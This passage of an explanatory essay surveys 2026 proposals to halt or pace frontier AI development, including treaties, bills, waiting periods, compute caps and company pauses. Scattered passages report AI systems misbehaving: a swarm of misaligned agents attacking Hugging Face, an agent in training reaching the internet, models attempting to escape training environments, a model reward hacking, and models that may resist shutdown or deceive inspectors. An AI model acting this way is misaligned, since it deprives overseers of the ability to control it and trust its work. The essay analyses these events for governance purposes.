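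Articles XI and XIII set up procedures for disputes and for testing permitted models. Article XII allows a country to take "Protective Actions" against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to retaliate, but the treaty also allows strikes on countries that never joined and so never made that promise. The drafters probably could not have avoided this, since they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. But a strike under the treaty could start a war if the intelligence about a data centre turned out to be wrong.

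Article XV makes the treaty's duration unlimited, though the restrictions could end once alignment methods had been shown to work. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

Part of the treaty's design is already out of date. In August 2025 its authors thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training and worry less about how people used finished models. By November 2026 METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A treaty signed now would therefore also need to restrain some uses of existing models, which the authors describe as harder.

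### Plan A: an agreement first and a pause later

The AI Futures Project also wants to delay superintelligence, but it would let AI become much more capable before the halt. Its proposal, *AI 2040*, is a detailed story about the future, presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

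According to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the plan has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open. The five-year pause is longer than early press coverage suggested, and the agreement continues after it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls the joint system of regulation the plan's "linchpin".

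According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, economic growth in the story is faster than at any time in history, and only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. People in the story use the decade to work on alignment and to spread control of the technology widely.

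The AI 2040 group calls a complete halt "Plan S", and Lifland, who writes for the project, uses that name for Scher and colleagues' treaty. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the group argues against a complete and permanent halt because it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race might then resume when relations between countries were even worse. The group also argues that the longer the halt lasted, the more time secret projects would have to succeed. Scher and colleagues accept both dangers, and write that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The two groups differ mainly on how long they expect a halt to hold.

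In December 2026 the AI Futures Project took a more urgent position than in its story. Responding to Amodei's outline for legislation, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development "as soon as possible", and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies should resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland argued that pausing before a deal would gain time and show China that the United States was serious.

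This plan depends on how long the United States could wait. Scher and colleagues' figure of six months would leave very little time to negotiate a treaty. Gan's economic model gives twelve months. In the model, a follower that learns from the leader's discoveries has less to copy once the leader stops, so it takes longer to catch up than the original gap suggests. But Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's figures, including the twelve months, so it illustrates the group's assumption and does not independently confirm it. Even a year would be short for negotiating an arms control treaty. START I, the nuclear treaty that Scher and colleagues use as a precedent, took nine years of intermittent talks.

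### Public appeals, from PauseAI to the House of Lords

Most appeals for a halt are far less detailed than these two plans. PauseAI has campaigned since May 2023 for an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Under its proposal, developers could train a general AI system only if they could guarantee its safety, and could release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the proposal would probably stop frontier training for a very long time, since no developer can give that guarantee today. PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, has called for binding treaties. As proof that governments can agree on such treaties, he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

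*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, instead aims to prevent superintelligence for a fixed period of twenty years. A fixed period is easy to understand and check, and it lets companies and governments know how long they have to prepare. But it may not match the time needed to solve alignment, which researchers might do in ten years or still not have done after forty.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports doing so. Under the second condition, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it was safe, perhaps because people did not want to lose their jobs or hand so much power to a few companies. The statement attracted a broad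 coalition partly because it was brief, so signatories did not have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition or what it would cover. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one answer to those questions.

In February 2026, as governments met in New Delhi, Lord Hunt took up the statement's demand in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords and former minister, wanted Britain to lead efforts to secure an international moratorium. He argued that Britain had regulated fertility treatment early, started the AI summits, and helped negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and land mines. He also thought an arms race would endanger the countries leading it, since they could lose control of their own military systems.

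Hunt reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Each company may be willing to stop but unwilling to stop first, which is a reason for a government to bring them together. Britain could do this, but it could not secure an agreement by itself, and Hunt did not explain how it would persuade Washington or Beijing.

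### Krueger's proposal to change the chips

Krueger would start his indefinite international moratorium immediately and enforce it through hardware. He and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The new chips would run only approved models, so anyone who stole or smuggled them could not use them to train a better model.

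The proposal responds to the objection that rivals would cheat. A country that wanted to train a model in secret would have to hide a large stock of old chips or build its own factories, and Krueger thinks either would be very difficult. His group estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the number of chips remaining is what matters. If the world had ten million chips, the missing 0.1 percent would be ten thousand.

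Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the existing chips and shut down the factories, rather than only supervise the chips. They estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. Krueger's chips are an attempt to avoid that choice by keeping the services people already use while removing the equipment for building more powerful models. Someone would still have to decide which models to approve and stop people from altering the chips.

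### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) brought the demand for a halt to Congress. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

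The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had its rules in place. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the agency would take advice from a board of experts, monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company.

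The sponsors' two accounts of the ban differ on whether it would cover AI systems that can resist shutdown. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes among the banned systems those with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The sponsors' summary of the bill lists the same ability as one that developers would remove under the agency's supervision. A developer whose model resisted shutdown in a test would have built an illegal system under the first version, but would have to fix it under the second. The difference matters because some existing models may already have such abilities.

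The sponsors also give reasons other than safety. Sanders said the future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and Casar complained that the food truck industry faces more regulation than advanced AI. Someone could agree with both of them and still think extinction very unlikely.

Krueger says many people dismissed the bill in September as a messaging exercise. Its sponsors were still pushing it on 1 December, according to Common Dreams, and Congress had not passed it. The bill would bind only those under American law, so by Scher and colleagues' estimate it might gain about six months unless other countries followed. The sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Passing the bill could send China the signal Lifland wants, or simply give Chinese companies a chance to catch up.

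### What to stop, and when

Advocates of a halt agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build now, but they disagree about how far short of it to stop. Banning only superintelligence seems the mildest choice because it leaves everything else legal, but it requires someone to recognise superintelligence before it exists, which these advocates say nobody can do. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their cap well below the size of existing models. Sanders and Casar avoid it only while their pause lasts. Once the agency has written its rules and development resumes, their permanent ban will work only as well as the agency can predict which training runs would produce a superintelligence.

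They disagree more sharply about when to stop. Krueger, PauseAI and the sponsors of the bill want a halt immediately. Scher and colleagues want one as soon as the United States and China agree, and would begin with smaller steps, such as sharing information, to build trust. All four want to stop before AI can take over AI research. In Plan A's scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts before the stop. Scher and colleagues would consider this reckless, because models that good could speed up the building of their successors.

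Plan A depends on a supervised system holding AI at that level for five years. If the system works, the world gets most of the benefits of advanced AI and has expert-level help with alignment. But if models at that level can deceive their inspectors, the pause will have come too late. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it. The group therefore judges a halt by how well it prepares the world for when development resumes. Sanders and Casar would outlaw superintelligence forever, so for them a successful halt would never need to end.

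## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Many people who fear losing control of AI do not want to halt its development. They want AI capabilities to grow more slowly, and they want someone to have a reliable way to slow development further when needed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. Pacing means developing AI faster when security and institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not.

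If slowing AI development works, the world avoids many of the drawbacks of a halt. But supporters have to show that some mechanism would slow companies down enough to matter.

### From an option to a plan

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic asked only for the option to slow or pause development. A month later, the employees' letter called for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted in support, and that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

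Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, say the letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Someone could accept the first two and still prefer to put the effort into defences.

In September Amodei went further, saying that companies must slow down and not only prepare to. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

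The damage figure expresses a worry and doesn't come from a model. The claim about speed has better support, from METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared the pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably explained most, but not all, of the increase. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

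Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

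In November he turned this into five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a model that presents an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators check that companies do what they claim.
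4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

A company with a clean record could satisfy the first three without ever slowing down. The waiting period is the only one of the five that would routinely slow every frontier company.

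In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. The first reason is an argument against America stopping alone, and is much weaker against a pause that China joined and that both sides could check. The other two would count against even a worldwide pause, but they also need the most defence. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, and wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Until he answers, it is hard to know whether better verification would change his mind.

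### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law would apply the wait only to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

Anthropic's 14-day trial covers only models that advance the frontier. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, reports that once Anthropic has confirmed that a model is safe to use internally, staff may use it for safety and security research during the wait. This gives human researchers some time to study a new model before it starts to shape its successor. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times.

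Gould and Bostock pointed out that a 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because research continues with the previous model during the wait. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each new model takes 120 units of research to build. A company's staff complete 1 unit a day with model A, and would complete 1.25 with model B and 1.5 with model C. Model B finishes training today.

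| | No wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Building model C | 96 days with B | 60 days with A, then 48 with B: 108 days |
| Building model D | 80 days with C | 60 days with B, then 30 with C: 90 days |
| Model D is ready after | 176 days | 198 days |

The company has sat through two waits, 120 days in all, and has lost 22 days. For each wait, the loss is

delay = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

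If the new model makes research only slightly faster, the wait delays research by almost nothing. If it doubles the speed of research, the delay is half the length of the wait. If the new model could do research that the old one could not do at all, the company would lose nearly the whole period.

Making companies wait before they use new models for AI research has an unusually attractive feature for a safety rule, which is that it should appeal both to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself and to people who fear it will. The doubters should expect the wait to do little harm, while the others should expect it to have its largest effect when they need it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes this point about a longer wait, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

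Lifland has estimated the delay with the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Under those assumptions, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation.

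These figures are medians, and Lifland says the estimate for the longer wait is highly uncertain. They also depend on judgements about how strongly AI will accelerate research. In its August post, the AI Futures Project ran the model with the personal estimates of two members, Kokotajlo and Lifland, as alternative starting points. The figures are therefore best read as estimates of a waiting period's effect if the group is broadly right about recursive self-improvement. If it is wrong and progress is slower, the delay should shrink, for the reason given in the example.

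Lifland's assumption about coverage is generous, as he acknowledges, because Amodei's rule applies only to a significantly more capable model. A company could improve its models in many steps too small to trigger the rule, which would make the real delay shorter than the estimate.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as research that improves capabilities. An engineer could plainly use the new model to find holes in the company's security, but not to speed up the training code. It is less clear whether the engineer could use it to build a better monitoring tool that also catches errors in training runs. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these judgments with practice. It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

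Under its nine-month version, a company would also probably release a model to the public before its own researchers could use it, so outsiders would learn what the model could do before it had influenced its successors. The long lag would delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, would accept a six-month lag as a stopgap.

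### Caps on computing power for AI research

A company can also slow down by using less of its computing power to improve its AI. Companies need compute to train models, run experiments and run the AI agents that help their researchers, as well as to serve customers. If a rule caps the share used for research, a company can sell the freed compute, so it can slow down without necessarily losing income. A research cap covers everything a company does to improve its models, while Scher and colleagues' treaty would cap individual training runs.

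*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how a company could slow AI development without stopping it. The company logs every job on its chips and the chip-hours used. It converts the hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit, then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they contributed to more capable AI. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them. Once competitors and the public can trust the totals, the company can commit to lowering the share of compute for capability research, or a regulator can require it. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

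They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the burst of progress they expect once AI improves itself) by a year. That is a much larger effect than Lifland finds for a waiting period. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable arrangement in place.

How much a cap achieves depends on whether AI progress needs compute at every step. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of that length. This result depends on the assumption, which the paper describes as contestable, that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. The assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by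 software alone, which many supporters of pacing fear.

There is some reason to take that possibility seriously. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes watching a new model solve one open mathematical problem after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people have often missed simple ideas in the field for years. He also notes that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. If the important discoveries need few experiments, a cap on compute will do less than Larsen and Dean hope.

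Companies could also game a cap. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are fairly easy to get round, and the AI Futures Project's August post describes how. A developer could have an outside customer generate training data and send it back, or train on records of customers' conversations. Either way, the compute would count as customer service. Larsen and Dean's disclosures therefore list separately any customer compute that feeds back into training. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition of capability research, but they count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer.

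The August post suggests a way to avoid arguing about definitions. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, and they would have to publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. But companies would keep their best methods out of anything they had to publish, and safety research on second-rate methods may be less useful. The group would start with a requirement of about 5 percent and raise it if the rule seemed to be working.

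The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed percentage has another drawback, because most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with alignment. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues on similar grounds for controls that regulators can tighten or loosen, since nobody knows when the critical period will come. The proposal combines a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

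### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity score

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and Brockman set out a different approach. OpenAI proposed that developers should observe "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and pass each successive capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

Amodei wants to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Brockman support limits for a different reason. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible for humans to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to remove the need for a limit. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

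A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text that it did not see in training. Before each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, then over a text of N tokens

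log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>).

Perplexity is the exponential of that number, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's internal computer code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5, 2.1 and 2.0. The differences look tiny, which partly explains why the measure is hard to interpret.

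Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is a new method to replace the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's proposal likewise says the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared measure, and Pachocki lists several himself. Most seriously, it captures progress in pretraining but misses much of what happens afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A regulator who relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in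 that time. Worse, a binding limit on perplexity would encourage companies to focus on the kinds of training it doesn't capture.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft made a direct comparison by using OpenAI's test data and tokenization, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte instead, a related measure that does not depend on how a developer divides the text. They would also need a common test set. Diario TI notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from the company's own private code.

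The perplexity score also does not correspond to any particular skill. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. No text is perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but its value is unknown. Near the floor, a very small improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

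It is also unclear how perplexity would help to set a limit "relative to people". OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but the score does not put people and models on one scale. OpenAI would use it with other evaluations, and the comparison with people would have to rely mostly on those.

Even so, a poor measure may be better than none. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. thezvi adds that the trend within one company's models is informative even when nobody can compare it with another company's. These arguments justify publishing the scores, but a limit that binds every company needs much more justification.

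### Who would hold the brake

OpenAI's text doesn't set a first limit, specify a penalty for crossing one, or say who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman say they want shared standards because OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, to its own disadvantage, without knowing whether competitors were being as careful. But an agreement that nobody checks would leave OpenAI in the same position. Audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would at least let companies see whether others were following the agreement.

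In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay by asking who should have authority over the pace of AI development. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way, and that they amount to letting the AI industry regulate itself.

Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn for the same work will eventually apply to join them. If the company's own funders pay a competitive salary, the evaluators will hardly be independent. He thinks the result would probably resemble the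 relationship between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company it audited, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

The charge of self-regulation was somewhat unfair even in September. Amodei had called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and he argued that firms should set voluntary standards in parallel because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He answered the charge more fully in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants a federal law that mostly leaves states free to go further, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

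Karpf's worry about independence still applies, because a law can require evaluators without making them well paid or free to publish. thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic also states in its filing for its stock market listing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That statement is a good reason to want someone outside the company to have the power to slow development, even though lawyers would probably insist on it whatever the company intended.

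### Too little, or too much

Critics who want a halt think these measures are far too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. The waiting period looks short even by Amodei's standard. In September he hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would provide less than half a year.

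Amodei can reply that 60 to 90 days would be only the initial length of the wait, and that his law would also allow the government to block dangerous models. Westover doubts that blocking would come in time. He compares relying on it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that Amodei also thinks the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Lifland would respond by pausing first and negotiating during the pause. He still calls the 60-to-90-day rule a good first step, and thinks the 14-day trial is useful partly as practice.

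Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, especially if governments implement it badly. They would wait until automated research passed a threshold of severe risk before encouraging companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI.

Leicht thinks governments will soon try to slow AI down anyway, as incidents accumulate and politicians hear more about self-improvement. If nobody has prepared a better method, he expects them to shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their compute for customers. The AI Futures Project lists the compute order as the first option in its pacing proposal. The group describes it as a temporary pause because companies would have no compute left to train new frontier models. It also thinks the US government could issue the order with almost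 no preparation.

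## Pauses triggered by danger signs, and the pauses companies have made themselves

Some people would let AI development continue until there are signs of danger. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer promises that if a test or an incident reveals a particular danger, it will hold back until it has adequate protections. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to delay the model until customers could not easily get that help from it.

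Pauses triggered by danger signs have an advantage over pauses with set dates. The signatories of the 2023 letter had to guess that six months was the right length, and they asked for a halt before anyone had shown that the next model would be dangerous. With an if-then commitment, a company loses time only if the danger appears, so even people who doubt that it will can accept the terms. But the commitment works only if tests find the danger before it does harm, and if the company keeps its promise just when it has built its most valuable model.

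### Coordinated pausing

Keeping the promise is harder if competitors carry on. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, addressed this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
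3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put protections in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. If A stops alone, companies B and C catch up. Under the scheme, B and C also stop work on similar models, so A loses much less by being honest about what it found.

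Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange such pauses. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause together, or share an auditor and agree to stop if any of their models failed its tests. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. Agreements between companies may breach competition law. All four versions need tests that every company accepts, because otherwise a company could dismiss another's failed test as irrelevant to its own model.

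No group of leading developers appears to have adopted the scheme. Companies instead wrote individual policies, which left out the third step.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Staff would test models for these capabilities again each time effective compute grew fourfold, to reduce the chance that a model would pass a level unnoticed.

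OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

A year later Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company had stronger protections ready, so it released the model with them and did not need to pause. An if-then commitment should work this way when the developer has prepared in time. The case does not show whether Anthropic would have paused without those protections.

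Nine months later, Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around a safety roadmap, risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, with provisions for outside review. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer.

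One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, because if a careful company stops and careless ones do not, someone still builds the dangerous model and the careful company has less influence over what happens next.

A board member also defended the change, writing that the company should respond flexibly and not tie itself to the mast. This is an odd metaphor for Anthropic, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. The main reason to promise a pause in advance is similar, since a company with a dangerous and very profitable model will be tempted to judge the danger acceptable.

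The competitive argument can also keep every company from pausing if they all accept it. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each promises to stop only if it has a significant lead. None of them has one, so none will stop, even if all three believe their own models are dangerous.

Anthropic can also rewrite its policy at any time. The changelog in the July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. Revising the policy often may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it gives competitors little reason to rely on any particular promise.

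Demis Hassabis had the same worry about competitors when he offered, at Davos in January 2026, to back a pause if others joined. Semafor reports that he and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators becoming involved. Hassabis's offer does not require Google to do anything until someone organises the others.

### What stopped in 2026

Less than six months after dropping its promise, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, and so did OpenAI. The details of these summer pauses come mainly from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

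| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, work on products | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | New security and monitoring requirements |
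| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the strictest security rules | Astra work that did meet them | Different for each task | Evidence that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability | Moving each task to a more secure environment |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks for most training; some still paused on 31 August | Four incidents during security tests | New monitoring and rules for testers |
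| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security testing | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | An agent in training reached the internet | Repairs and further security tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Research and development | At least six weeks, to January | No incident; a higher internal standard | Anthropic's own decision |

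OpenAI's summer pause covered only some of its work. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Some press reports described the pause as a stop to Astra's training, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says only that the company paused "certain training for Astra" and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

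OpenAI had also acted immediately after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of work separately before deciding whether to resume it. This was perhaps the most useful of the summer measures, because it removed the means for another attack while engineers were still working out what had gone wrong.

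OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to a successful if-then commitment. The company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, includes a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level and paused the Astra work that did not meet its strictest rules. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with limits on its hacking abilities.

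A capability test led OpenAI to hold back its Astra model, and new protections came before the release. However, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided when the protections were good enough. The White House knew about the delay because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

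### Anthropic's interruptions before and after the summer incidents

Anthropic's summer pause was also partial. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic's own account limits it to "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the artificial settings in which a model practises. During the pause, Anthropic built a tool that detects and blocks attempts to escape these environments and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests and resumed them after setting new rules for the testers.

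Two interruptions earlier in the year attracted less attention. In February Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks properly. They discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and continued from an earlier checkpoint. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. A review found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

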